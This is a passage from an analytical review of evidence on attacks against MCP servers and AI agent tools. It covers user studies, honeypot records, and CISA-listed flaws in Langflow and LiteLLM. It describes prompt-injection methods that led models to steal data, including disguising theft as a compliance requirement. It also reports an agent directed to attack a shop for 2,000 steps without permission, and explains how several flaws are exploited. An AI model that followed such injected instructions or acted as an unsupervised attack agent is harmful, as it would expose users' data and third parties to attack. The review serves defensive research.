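Someone who picked three servers at random would have a 71% chance of including a malicious one, compared with 75% in the study. The participants showed no clear tendency to choose or avoid the malicious servers.

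Song and colleagues then told the participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked which ones. One person found all four and eight found none. Participants identified 1.15 correctly on average, compared with 1.23 for someone naming four servers at random. For participants who named fewer than four, a score of 1.15 would be better than chance. Fourteen participants said they relied mainly on reading the source code, which few people do before installing a server.

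The study is good evidence that people cannot recognise a well-disguised malicious server from its page, but it is not a reliable measure of how often they install one. The researchers chose to make nearly a third of the imitation marketplace malicious, and the participants knew that the servers were not for real use and that they risked nothing by choosing a bad one. The interviews are more informative about daily habits. Nine participants admitted that they stopped reading permission requests closely after the first few uses, and five habitually turned on automatic approval. This gives some support to Invariant Labs' suspicion about "always allow".

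Song and colleagues also submitted a test server to three real marketplaces, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. Its documentation stated that it simulated malicious behaviour, yet all three accepted it and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The suspicious function did nothing, so a scanner that looked only for harmful code would have found none, but reading the documentation would have revealed the server's purpose.

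### Demonstrations that reached strangers

A few researchers have tested the distribution of skills and packages on the public. In early 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill whose code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. In 2024 Bar Lanyado, another security researcher, reported more than 30,000 authentic downloads of an empty package he had published. He had given it a name that language models tended to invent when they recommended software.

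These experiments test whether strangers will install the attacker's software, which laboratory studies assume. The 16 machines are stronger evidence than the 30,000 downloads because code ran on those machines. Neither figure is a success rate, since nobody knows how many people saw the skill or the package and did not download it. An attacker might reach no one if the software had a less appealing name, or many more people by continuing for months.

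The objection to such experiments is that the people in them did not consent. To count the machines, the code has to report back from them, so the researcher learns something about each one, and the owners have only the researcher's word that the code did nothing else. The code could also cause damage by accident. When Ananto and colleagues tested servers on their own machine, one server deleted files outside its folder and another closed terminal sessions that did not belong to it. On a stranger's machine, that would have been real damage. Kumar and colleagues record actual harm in three of the 86 research demonstrations in their registry.

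Padilla's audit raises a milder version of the same problem. He sent attack inputs to working servers without asking their owners, though he kept no data and reported what he found. CISA would not count this as exploitation, because it excludes security research, but it would look much like an attack in the owner's logs. Song and colleagues avoided the problem by publishing a harmless server, disclosing its purpose and removing it afterwards. This meant they learned nothing about how many real users would have installed a disguised server.

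### The case for demonstrations, and their limits

The main argument for demonstrations is that they get flaws fixed before attackers use them, and Cyata's experience supports this. In June 2025 it reported that the Git server ignored the user's folder setting. A day later the report was marked "informative", meaning no fix was required. In July Cyata sent a second report showing that an attacker could run code. Anthropic reopened the case that month, accepted it in September and released the fix in December. The working attack seems to have persuaded Anthropic to act after a description of the weakness had failed to.

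EchoLeak has no known victims, but that does not prove that Aim exaggerated or that its demonstration prevented any attacks. There would be no victims if the flaw was fixed in time, or if no attacker would ever have bothered with it.

The defence also works better for some flaws than for others. Microsoft's patch protected every Copilot customer at once, but Anthropic's protects only people who update, and the GitHub leak has no patch. *mcp-security-workshop* (2026), a March 2026 catalogue of MCP exploits and demonstrations, lists 15 attacks that work through the text a model reads or through users who approve requests out of fatigue. It rates 12 of them as only partly preventable. Publishing such an attack warns defenders but also shows attackers how to carry it out, and an attack on the coding agent Cline did follow a published finding.

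Demonstrations cannot show how often attacks happen. Shaikh and Montaruli's 22.9% is the chance that an attack works once the malicious server is installed. To estimate the risk to an ordinary user, we would have to multiply it by the chance that the user installs such a server, and the experiment provides no evidence about that chance. The risk would be about one in 44 if one user in ten installed the server, and about one in 4,400 if one in a thousand did.

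The 22.9% is also an average over attacks that the researchers chose, some of which never worked. In the same experiment, instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66% of the time. A real attacker would drop the attacks that failed, try the best ones repeatedly and look for users with weaker models. They might also use none of the 45 methods and steal a password instead.

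## What decoy servers and server logs recorded

Laboratory tests start with the attacker already in position, so they don't show how often attackers turn up. To measure that, researchers put decoys on the internet or read the logs of existing servers. Most researchers who have published results work for companies that sell protection against attacks. Only some of their decoys imitated MCP servers, while others imitated AI gateways or Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware.

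### November 2025 to January 2026

GreyNoise (2025) reported on 5 November that strangers found all three of its MCP decoys within days, after which activity levelled off. The visitors sent the generic web requests and login probes that reach any machine on the internet, and nobody sent an attack written for MCP. GreyNoise also saw scans for MCP servers increase across its wider sensor network. Its summary of the experiment does not give the duration or the number of visitors.

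*What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), a commentary published two days later, called it strange that GreyNoise had seen no security vendors scanning the whole internet for MCP servers. It also suggested trying an MCP server with its code on GitHub, which the experiment had not included.

Two months later, GreyNoise did record attacks on MCP servers. OffSeq's *GreyNoise Labs Weekly OAST Report* (2026) summarises the company's findings for 3 to 9 January. It describes three campaigns, whose exploits included command injection against MCP servers. In command injection, the attacker puts a system command into an input that the server should treat as plain data. The senders used callbacks, in which a successful exploit makes the target contact an address the sender is watching. Both attackers and legitimate security testers use callbacks.

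GreyNoise also ran Ollama decoys and counted 91,403 "attack sessions" on them between October 2025 and January 2026. SOCRadar's *Enumeration Campaign* reports that 80,469 of these, or 88%, fell in the 12 days from 28 December to 8 January. One of the two campaigns behind the traffic used a callback service that ProjectDiscovery provides for security testing, according to SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm*. Some of the people behind these sessions may therefore have been looking for bugs to report.

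Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, ran a decoy for 40 days during the same winter. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) reported that it recorded 35,000 attack sessions, "averaging 972 attacks per day". At that rate, 35,000 sessions would take 36 days, not 40. Their announcement uses "session" and "attack" interchangeably and defines neither.

Much of the activity Cohen and Fogel describe was preparation for selling access to other people's models. People linked to an online marketplace found open AI servers, apparently through Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected devices. They then tested which models each server offered, usually two to eight hours after a public scan. The marketplace advertised access to more than 30 model providers, at discounts that Techzine put at 40 to 60%.

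By late January, a separate campaign looking for MCP servers made up 60% of the decoy's attack traffic. Cohen and Fogel believe its operators were preparing to move into companies' internal networks. They say an intruder could use an MCP server to read source code or copy a database, for example, but they report no visitor who did so. Under CISA's rule, searching for servers does not count as exploitation. The 60% figure covers only the end of the period, so it does not show how many MCP sessions there were.

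### An ordinary web host in July 2026

The scans also reached machines that had nothing to do with AI. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from a small web host with a WordPress site and a few other low-traffic sites. He is a handler at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes daily reports on attack activity.

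The host ran no MCP server, but 49 addresses sent it correctly formed MCP handshakes, more than sent any other type of probe in his data. Visitors also looked for the settings and credential files of coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor, which a developer might copy to a public website by mistake. For the credential files, they checked only whether the file existed, which saves time when scanning a very large number of machines. The AI-related probes totaled about 200 requests, and older targets still drew more traffic.

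Santander Pelaez concluded that this was "not one researcher". That is probably right, but he did not separate out known research scanners, and one organisation can scan from many addresses. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* describes MCP as easy to identify in the company's scan data, so some of the handshakes may have come from surveys like that one. Nothing on the host answered the handshakes, so the logs cannot show what the senders would have done next.

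### The open MCP decoy of May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, researchers ran a decoy MCP server that answered requests, required no password, and recorded what visitors did with it. The published account is a short summary on OffSeq, a threat-information site, which took it from AlienVault OTX, an exchange where security staff share data about attacks. The summary credits only "security researchers". Its figures are specific and consistent with one another, but it does not explain how they were counted, so other researchers cannot check the method.

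| What the source did | Number of sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the decoy | About 1,000 | |
| Spoke MCP | 596 | 60% of all visitors |
| Exploited the decoy | 24 | 4% of those that spoke MCP |
| Looked for credentials | 19 | 79% of those that exploited it |
| Tried to break out of the container | 4 | 17% of those that exploited it |

A container is an isolated environment for running a program, and an intruder who escapes from one may be able to control the whole machine.

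Of the decoy's 1,000 visitors, 24 (2.4%) exploited it. A headline could accurately report the number of visitors or the number of intruders, though the first is about 40 times the second. The other 572 sources that used MCP did not exploit anything. Some may have been surveys or directories, and others may have been attackers compiling a list of servers to return to.

The intruders ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and looked in the server's store of secrets 248 times, for a total of 1,131 actions, or an average of 47 per source. They didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the server let anyone who asked do these things. Some intruders also created accounts that would let them back in later, or explored Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage containers.

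Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. If all 877 were made in July and the 1,131 actions are the total number of tool calls, there were 215 in June and the rise was steady. However, the summary omits the date the decoy went online and the number of intruders each month. A single automated visitor could have made several hundred of the July calls.

The clearest evidence of hostile intent came after the intruders had left, when someone used three of the stolen credentials on a live account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In two of those cases, the user tried to run language models through Bedrock, Amazon's paid model service. Someone conducting a survey would have no reason to do this. The account may well have belonged to the researchers, since people who run decoys often plant keys to see who uses them. If so, this was an attempted theft with no outside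 victim.

### A different decoy in the same months

Hammouchi and Lenzini of the University of Luxembourg kept a decoy online for eight weeks of the same period (*InferD*, 2026). It imitated 14 services on one machine, including Ollama, the AI gateway LiteLLM and an MCP server. The decoy gave prepared answers and never executed anything visitors sent.

The decoy servers recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Of those addresses, 71% sent only one request, and many belonged to known scanning services. Only three addresses sent code for the server to run, in 601 requests to the imitation LiteLLM gateway. All three used a feature that tests connections to MCP servers and can start a program on the gateway's machine.

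Nobody made a series of tool calls on the imitation MCP server or used the keys that the researchers had planted. Hammouchi and Lenzini call this "primarily a statement about the deployment, not about the world". They had not circulated the keys anywhere that thieves collect such keys. They also point out that a capable attacker could recognise the decoy by asking it a question that required reasoning.

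### What intruders did once inside

Most intruders on AI decoys wanted computing power, keys or access to models. For 90 days in 2026, the cloud security company Wiz monitored decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama and several tools for building agents. Its report, *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, gives no count of visitors or attacks, so it is evidence of attackers' methods but provides little information about how often attacks occurred.

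Attackers used the same LiteLLM connection test to download and start a cryptocurrency miner on the decoys. Their script replied as a working MCP server would, so the test appeared to succeed. It also deleted the downloaded files while the miner kept running in memory. On a decoy of Langflow, a tool for building agents, an attacker put the miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder, which an administrator would be less likely to question on a machine full of AI software. Wiz says attackers also installed miners by prompt injection, although the prompt it published is its own reconstruction.

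The attackers who tried to steal keys knew the software well. The master key that controls a LiteLLM gateway may not be stored in any file, so intruders on Wiz's decoys retrieved it from the running program. They also asked the gateway's model which model it was. Wiz infers that the answer helped them decide whether to steal the key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on.

The code that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured looked for about 80 named settings that commonly hold passwords and keys, and for credentials from the major cloud providers. It would have put what it found in the description of a fake MCP tool and sent that back in an ordinary reply to the attacker's request, so a company that watches only for suspicious outgoing connections would miss it. A second version appeared three days after the first and could also search Microsoft's Azure cloud and Kubernetes, so somebody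 was evidently still developing the code.

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, ran a larger network of decoys across several cloud providers. Its *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts. In almost 3,000 of them, attackers using just over 20 addresses tried to make LiteLLM send its keys to their own servers. In about 600 others, attackers using eight addresses exploited a different LiteLLM flaw. So more than a third of the attempts came from roughly 30 addresses.

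News coverage described the second group of attacks as faster than Zenity did. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports hundreds of attempts on the day of the patch. Zenity reported that attacks began within five days of the flaw's disclosure on 10 April and that the nearly 600 requests arrived over six weeks. Five days is still little time for an organisation that updates its software once a month.

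Some intruders sent their own work to Zenity's decoys as if these were free model services. One group, which had used up its paid credit, was running a system with five subordinate agents. Its error logs showed that it kept the decoy as a backup for when other services failed. Another person used a decoy to power Strix, an autonomous agent for testing security, and directed it at a French online shop with instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. This was an attack with an agent as well as an attack on AI infrastructure. If the decoy had been a real server, its owner might have appeared to be responsible for the attack on the shop.

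Sekoia, another security company, described a similar intruder in October 2026. Sekoia's decoy imitated Flowise, a platform that connects language models to company databases and tools. The intruder stole the credentials stored there, then gave the platform's AI agent information about real targets and tried to get it to help plan attacks.

### Sessions, attempts and attackers

These studies count different things. A request is a single message to a server. An analyst groups requests into sessions, each treated as one visit, and has to decide where each one ends. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four Ollama decoys from the Technical University of Denmark. Their paper, *OllamaDrama*, defines a session as a series of requests from the same address and client software that ends after 30 minutes without a new request.

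Under this rule, a monitoring program that checked a decoy once an hour for 84 days, the length of the Danish study, would produce 2,016 sessions. If the same program sent all 2,016 requests in one afternoon, without a long break, it would produce one session. Pillar's announcement gives no such rule for its 35,000 sessions, so they could represent many visitors or a few persistent ones.

| Source | Period | What was online | What the total counts |
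|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | Ollama decoys | 91,403 attack sessions |
| Cohen and Fogel | 40 days to January 2026 | A decoy of AI infrastructure | 35,000 attack sessions |
| Zenity | Includes April and May 2026 | A worldwide network of AI decoys | Nearly 10,000 attack attempts |
| Santander Pelaez | 14 days to July 2026 | An ordinary web host | About 200 AI-related requests |
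| OffSeq | May to July 2026 | An open MCP decoy | 1,131 actions by intruders |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 14 imitation services | 24,192 requests of any kind |
| Elzer and colleagues | 84 days to September 2026 | Four Ollama decoys | 290,887 requests of any kind |

An "attempt" usually means a request or group of requests that looks hostile to the analyst, and analysts differ on what counts as hostile. Elzer and colleagues recorded 3,832 requests to download a model. Such a request changes the server, so it looks more hostile than asking for the server's version number. But 2,232 of them used a dummy name, apparently to test whether the server would allow downloads at all. One firm might count those 2,232 as attacks and another as scanning.

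Most studies count attackers by internet address, which can overcount when one person rents many addresses or undercount when several people share one. The three addresses that sent code to Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy were on networks in Tunisia and Germany, but their requests all carried the same unusual software label. The requests could have come from one operator or from several people using the same tool.

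A few heavy users can also account for a large share of total requests. In the Danish study, one address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, or 22% of all recorded requests. A typical visitor to a decoy sent two or three.

Even if the firms all used the same unit, their totals would overlap. Elzer and colleagues used four decoys, whose address counts add up to 4,417. Only 2,793 different addresses visited, because about a third of them went to more than one decoy. Adding the counts would exaggerate the number of visitors by 58%. GreyNoise and Pillar were both watching in December and January, so the same scanners probably appear in both totals. Nobody can remove the duplicates without the underlying addresses, which the firms mostly do not share.

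These totals also include researchers' own scans. The Danish team names Shodan and Censys among the legitimate scanners that constantly visit servers like theirs, and warns against treating all traffic as malicious. Some research looks more hostile than routine scanning, including Padilla's test attacks on live MCP servers in July 2026, while the open MCP decoy was online. Filtering out known research addresses helps exclude the large scanning companies, but not a researcher working alone from a rented server.

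### Attacks that decoys miss

A decoy on the internet records only what strangers send to it. Hammouchi and Lenzini therefore say that theirs could not detect attacks through packages that people install or activity inside a victim's own network. Decoys miss attacks involving local MCP servers for the same reason. An attacker who publishes fake MCP servers on GitHub, as in a December 2026 case described in The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), waits for users to download them and doesn't need to scan for targets.

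Decoys also don't attract attackers who target a particular company. An attacker exploited a flaw in the German web host Mittwald's own MCP server and compromised 56 customer projects, according to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026). A generic decoy would not have had that flaw or any customer projects to compromise.

The decoys also leave a gap in the evidence about attacks through text that an agent reads while working. The GitHub and EchoLeak demonstrations both needed a user to ask the agent something, and a decoy has no such user. Elzer and colleagues saw visitors type manipulative prompts straight into their decoys, but saw no case of instructions hidden in a document or web page for an agent to read. Their decoys had no language model that could read such a page.

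Some attackers also try to avoid decoys. In July 2026 the Chinese security company QiAnXin described NadMesh, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that searches for AI services and steals cloud keys. According to The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026), it stops attacking a target after ten attempts to install its software return no result. It would soon add a decoy that never executes anything to its list of suspected honeypots. Researchers running such a decoy would still record the first attempts, but not what the botnet does after a successful break-in.

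Decoys can also make the danger look greater than it is for most server owners. The open MCP decoy let strangers run commands, which is rare. According to The Hacker News, Censys counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 on 6 May, of which roughly 90 advertised a tool for running commands. That is less than 1% by either count. An intruder has far less to gain from a server that only looks up train times, and the 4% who exploited the decoy might have left such a server alone.

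### Whether attacks increased after 2025

The difference between GreyNoise's quiet result and the 24 intruders of 2026 may not reflect a change over time, because the experiments differed in more than their dates. The open decoy offered commands, files and secrets, but GreyNoise's summary does not describe the tools on its servers. GreyNoise looked for attacks specific to MCP, whereas the open decoy apparently counted anyone who called a dangerous tool as an intruder. Three decoys are also too few to rule out frequent attacks on other servers.

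A decoy's design may greatly affect what it records. The Luxembourg decoy had more than twice as many visitors as the open decoy over the same months, but nobody worked through its MCP tools or used its keys. If one had run in 2025 and the other in 2026, the difference would have looked like a change over time.

The rise from 39 to 877 tool calls took place on a single decoy, so differences between experiments cannot explain it, but the decoy's age might. A new server takes time to appear in Shodan and similar search engines, so attackers who use them to choose targets arrive later. The same rise could have happened in 2025 if GreyNoise had offered the same tools and waited long enough.

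Some of the change seems to be real. GreyNoise had seen no MCP exploits in its autumn experiment, but OffSeq's summary shows that it was recording them by January. By mid-2026, both Wiz and the Luxembourg researchers had captured working attack code for LiteLLM's MCP features. The operator of the NadMesh botnet had put MCP at the top of its list of targets. Attackers also had more exposed servers to choose from. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* found almost three times as many as its earlier research had.

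The size of the increase is unknown, and MCP was still a small part of what attackers did. QiAnXin found that less than 1% of the exploit traffic NadMesh actually sent was aimed at running commands through MCP, compared with 30% for Docker, a widely used container system, and 22% for Jenkins, an older tool that automates software builds. GreyNoise could learn more by putting its three original configurations back online for the same length of time. Several MCP attacks on them would be strong evidence of an increase. If they again drew few or no such attacks, the open decoy's intruders were probably interested mainly in the command line.

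## Flaws confirmed as exploited

Evidence from decoys and real intrusions can lead CISA to list a flaw in its KEV catalog of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. By early September 2026, the catalog included at least ten flaws in agent tools or closely connected software. Eight were in two products, the agent-building tool Langflow and the AI gateway LiteLLM. The other two were in Kestra, a platform for automating workflows, and Starlette, a web-service toolkit that LiteLLM depends on.

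| Flaw | Type | Disclosed | Exploitation reported | Added to KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Runs a stranger's code while checking it | April 2025 | By May 2025 | May 2025 |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-34291 | Lets a malicious website act through a user's browser | December 2025 | | |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Runs code that a visitor submits to a public agent | March 2026 | March 2026, after about 20 hours | 25 March 2026 |
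| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | Database injection in the key check | April 2026 | April 2026, after about 36 hours | 8 May 2026 |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | Runs the command in an MCP connection test | April or May 2026 | By June 2026 | 8 June 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-55255 | | | By July 2026 | By 9 July 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection through several functions | | By August 2026 | By 6 August 2026 |
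| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | Failed token check opens MCP tools | June or July 2026 | By August 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Starlette, CVE-2026-48710 | Misread address defeats some login checks | May 2026 | By September 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
| Kestra, CVE-2026-49869 | Login bypass that leads to running scripts | | By August 2026 | 2 September 2026 |

The first listing, for a Langflow flaw, was the only one in the first half of 2025 (Security Affairs, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). CISA listed flaws much faster in 2026, adding three of the ten on a single day in September. A listing alone does not prove that there was a victim.

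### Langflow and the code it has to run

Langflow users build an agent by joining blocks on a screen. A block can contain Python code, so the server has to run code that users write. Several of the listed flaws also let people who were not users run code on the server.

The 2025 flaw was in a feature that checks code for errors, and Langflow's developers fixed it by requiring a login. MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) describes a similar flaw in a feature that has to work without a login, because it lets anyone use an agent that its owner has published. When a visitor opens the agent, the server should load the owner's saved definition. Until Langflow 1.9.0, it would also accept a different definition from the visitor and run any code it contained, with no sandbox.

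Organisations that had upgraded Langflow to version 1.9.0 to fix the March flaw were still exposed to the one CISA listed as exploited in August. The August flaw affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 and let an attacker without a login combine several functions to run code, according to *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's national incident response team. ThaiCERT had reported another Langflow listing a month earlier, in *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026).

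Kestra can also run code, and a careless access rule exposed that ability to people who hadn't logged in. FireCompass (2026) explains that Kestra accepted requests without a login if the address ended in a certain word, instead of checking the whole address. An attacker could use this to create a workflow. Because Kestra comes with plugins that run scripts, the workflow could run the attacker's commands with full control of its container.

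### A connection test that runs a command

To add a local MCP server to LiteLLM, an administrator enters the command that starts it. The administrator can test the server before saving the settings, and the test has to run that command.

According to MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-42271, the test accepted the full settings from whoever requested it and ran the command in them with the gateway's own privileges. It required a valid key but didn't check whether the key belonged to an administrator. An employee whose virtual key was meant only for asking a model questions could therefore run any program on the machine that held the company's provider keys. The attackers on Wiz's decoys exploited this flaw by submitting a cryptocurrency miner as if it were an MCP server.

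The flaw affected versions from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7. CISA listed it on 8 June, citing evidence of active exploitation, according to The Hacker News (2026). Wiz warns that any product that tests an MCP configuration by running its command could have the same flaw if an attacker can reach the test.

### A failed check that lets the caller in

The second MCP flaw in LiteLLM arose because requests to the gateway use the same field for two kinds of token. Usually the token is a LiteLLM key, which the gateway checks. But some MCP servers have their own OAuth logins, and for those the gateway is supposed to pass the token on without checking it.

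According to Corgea, a company that sells code-scanning software, LiteLLM first checked whether the token was a valid LiteLLM key. If that check failed, LiteLLM treated the token as possibly meant for the MCP server, created an empty user record and continued, without checking whether that server used OAuth. Wiz found that the empty record carried no restrictions, so a caller with a made-up token could get more access than an employee with a valid but limited key.

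The fix in version 1.84.0 lets a token pass through only if every server in the request is set up for OAuth. If LiteLLM cannot determine which server the request is for, it now rejects the request. Organisations that had installed 1.83.7 to fix the connection test also needed this update.

This flaw, CVE-2026-59822, gives an attacker access to the gateway's MCP tools but does not by itself let the attacker run code on the gateway. The damage depends on which tools the organisation has connected. An attacker would gain little from a tool that searches public documentation, but access to one that manages cloud servers might be more useful than the gateway's keys.

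The public evidence of exploitation is weaker than CISA's listing suggests. Wiz reported that attackers used the flaw on its decoys, but the example it published is a request for the gateway's list of models, with a one-character token. MITRE's record of the flaw, *LiteLLM* (2026), places it in LiteLLM's MCP connection, which is a different route from the one in Wiz's example. The request could have been a test of whether the gateway accepted meaningless tokens. Wiz may have recorded other requests that went further, and CISA may have had its own evidence.

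The third listed LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42208, allowed SQL injection, an attack programmers have known how to prevent for decades, and was unrelated to MCP. According to MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the gateway inserted the caller's key directly into the text of a database query while checking whether the key was valid. A caller could send database code in place of a key and read the gateway's stored data, which could include the credentials it managed.

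### How the Starlette flaw removes the login

The connection test at least required a key. A flaw in Starlette removed that requirement on some gateways.

When a browser requests a page, it sends the name of the site and the path of the page separately. Starlette used the path to decide which part of the program should answer. It also joined the name and the path to rebuild the full address, which other parts of the program could read. X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* shows that Starlette did not check that the name was valid. An attacker could add characters to the name so that the path in the rebuilt address differed from the path requested.

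For example, a gateway might let anyone view its status page but require a key for the connection test. An attacker could request the connection test and alter the site name so that the rebuilt address appears to lead to the status page. A login check that relies on the rebuilt address would let the request through, and Starlette would then use the real path and deliver it to the connection test.

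Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) reports that the company confirmed this attack on LiteLLM in a demonstration on 1 June, six days after the Starlette flaw's CVE record appeared. The company, which sells automated security tests, including one for this attack, rated the combination 10 out of 10 for severity. The attack works only on gateways running old versions of both LiteLLM and Starlette. If only Starlette is updated, an attacker needs a key again, but an ordinary employee's key is still enough to run commands.

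Red Hat, which includes Starlette in several of its products, rates the flaw as moderate because it bypasses a login only if an application relies on the rebuilt address for its access checks. X41 D-Sec, the German security firm that found the flaw, rated it high because it had found popular open-source projects that did this. Both ratings are reasonable, since the flaw is harmless in one product and gives an attacker control of the whole machine in another. The KEV catalog has a single entry for all of them.

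Attackers may not need either flaw. Corgea cites a Wiz test of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, which found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no key. A software update may not fix such a gateway, and CISA has no flaw to list when an owner has left the default key unchanged.

### How quickly attacks began

Attackers compromised Langflow systems in 20 hours, according to an analysis by the cloud security company Sysdig that is linked in MITRE's record of the March Langflow flaw. For LiteLLM's database flaw, the figure usually given is about 36 hours. That fits *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026), which dates the first attacks to the end of April, days after the flaw became public.

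Few organisations can test and install an update in 20 hours, especially over a weekend. But such figures come from cases where researchers caught an early attack, so they are not typical of agent tools. Flaws that nobody has attacked have no time to exploitation, and a study that leaves them out will make attackers look faster than they are.

The date each flaw became public is also uncertain. Horizon3.ai dates the disclosure of LiteLLM's connection-test flaw to 20 April, but GitHub reserved its CVE number on 26 April and MITRE's record appeared on 8 May. Corgea mentions a June disclosure for the token flaw, but the record is from 8 July. Developers often publish a fix or warning on their project's page before the CVE record appears, and attackers can read it there. Wiz says attackers who target open-source AI software often start when a fix appears in the code, before the flaw has a CVE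 number.

Red Hat dates the database flaw's publication to 28 April, and attacks had begun by the end of that month. The CVE record did not appear until 8 May, the same day CISA added the flaw to its catalog. A company that waited for either before responding would have started more than a week after the attacks began.

The interval between the CVE record and the KEV listing was five days for the March Langflow flaw, 31 for the flaw in LiteLLM's connection test, 56 for LiteLLM's token flaw and 99 for the Starlette flaw. These intervals measure how long it took for evidence of exploitation to reach CISA and satisfy it. Attackers may have started at any point before the listing.

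CISA marked the token flaw "Exploitation: none" on 9 July, the day after its record appeared, but listed it as exploited eight weeks later. The same label on the mcp-remote flaw is therefore weak evidence that nobody has exploited it.

### Reports about Qilin and MuddyWater

A KEV entry has no field for the attacker's name, though it has one for use in ransomware campaigns, in which criminals lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them unless the victim pays. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that CISA has not attributed the seven flaws it listed on 2 September, including those in LiteLLM, Starlette and Kestra, to any one attacker or campaign.

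The ransomware group Qilin is the attacker most often linked to LiteLLM. Wiz writes that "external researchers" have linked Qilin to attacks that combine the connection-test and Starlette flaws, but does not claim to have seen Qilin on its own decoys. Indusface's *CVE-2026-42271* mentions the link in a timeline entry for 9 June but describes no victim, ransom note or malware to support it. The same entry gives the wrong date for the KEV listing, which was 8 June according to NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database.

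EIP reports that VulnCheck also marks the connection-test flaw as used in known ransomware campaigns. This could be independent confirmation, but VulnCheck accepts public reports of exploitation, so its label may rest on the same claim about Qilin. Nearly three months after the date Indusface gives for the link, the copy of CISA's Starlette entry in GCVE (2026) still lists ransomware use as "Unknown", which does not rule it out. The claim that Qilin has used these flaws is plausible, but the public evidence for it is still weak.

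MuddyWater, a hacking group that the US government has tied to Iran's intelligence ministry, is reported to have exploited Langflow. A Langflow server can connect to a company's databases, which would make it useful for espionage. CISA's listings cannot confirm the report because they would be the same whoever carried out the attacks. Researchers usually attribute an intrusion to a group like MuddyWater by matching the servers or malware used to those from earlier operations, but groups can share tools or copy each other. The exploitation of Langflow is therefore much better established than the attackers' identity.

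### What kinds of flaw are on the list

Only two of the ten flaws are in code written for MCP, and both are in LiteLLM. The Starlette flaw is in a general web component, but it can expose one of the LiteLLM flaws. At least six of the others are ordinary flaws in the platforms, such as running a stranger's code or mishandling a database query. None of the ten is a prompt injection, and none is in a coding editor.

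Even the two MCP flaws belong to old categories, command injection and faulty authentication. To make the gateway work with MCP servers, developers let it start programs named in requests and accept tokens it could not check itself. A gateway that only forwarded questions to models would not need to do either. In both cases, the developers failed to limit who could use these features.

For comparison, CIRCL showed 1,713 entries in CISA's KEV catalog in 2026, less than 0.6% of the more than 300,000 published CVEs. The share of flaws known to have been exploited depends heavily on the standard of evidence. Jacobs and colleagues used sensor detections and found a rate of 6.4%.

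Published flaws in agent tools seem more likely than average to be on CISA's list of exploited flaws. At the average rate of 0.6%, ten listings would correspond to about 1,700 published flaws, but agent tools probably have only hundreds. There is no agreed count, because it depends on whether products such as Kestra are included. The comparison also overstates the risk for a typical MCP server. Langflow and LiteLLM are popular, often exposed to the internet and hold valuable keys, so an attacker has more to gain from a flaw in either than from one in a small program on a single laptop.

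Agent tools still make up only about 0.6% of the catalog, but their share of recent additions is larger. A 2025 copy of CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* contained 1,414 entries, roughly 300 fewer than CIRCL's count. If nine of the ten agent-related flaws were among the entries added since that copy, they made up about 3% of those additions.

EPSS forecasts were a poor guide to which flaws CISA would list as exploited. FireCompass puts the Kestra flaw's EPSS score at 1.92% on 6 September, four days after CISA confirmed its exploitation. GCVE's record shows a score of 2.1% for the Starlette flaw when CISA listed it. The mcp-remote flaw, which has no confirmed exploitation, reached 77% in November. A security team that fixed flaws strictly in order of EPSS score would have started with mcp-remote of the three. However, these flaws were not chosen at random, and EPSS is not designed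 to predict KEV listings.

### What absence from the catalog means

CISA's conditions for a listing exclude some attacks from the catalog, however common they are. For example, CISA could not list the GitHub leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, even if attackers used it every day, because the leak doesn't rely on a bug in the server and has no patch.

CISA's evidence for the flaws it lists comes partly from the same companies that run decoys. Its notes on the Starlette record link to Wiz's report on its decoys and to a Microsoft report from 26 August that, according to eSecurity Planet, documented compromises of LiteLLM and Kestra. The KEV listing and the Wiz report are therefore probably not independent confirmations. Copies of the catalog can also overstate the evidence. GCVE labels CISA's Starlette entry "Successful Exploitation", although CISA's rule also accepts failed attempts.

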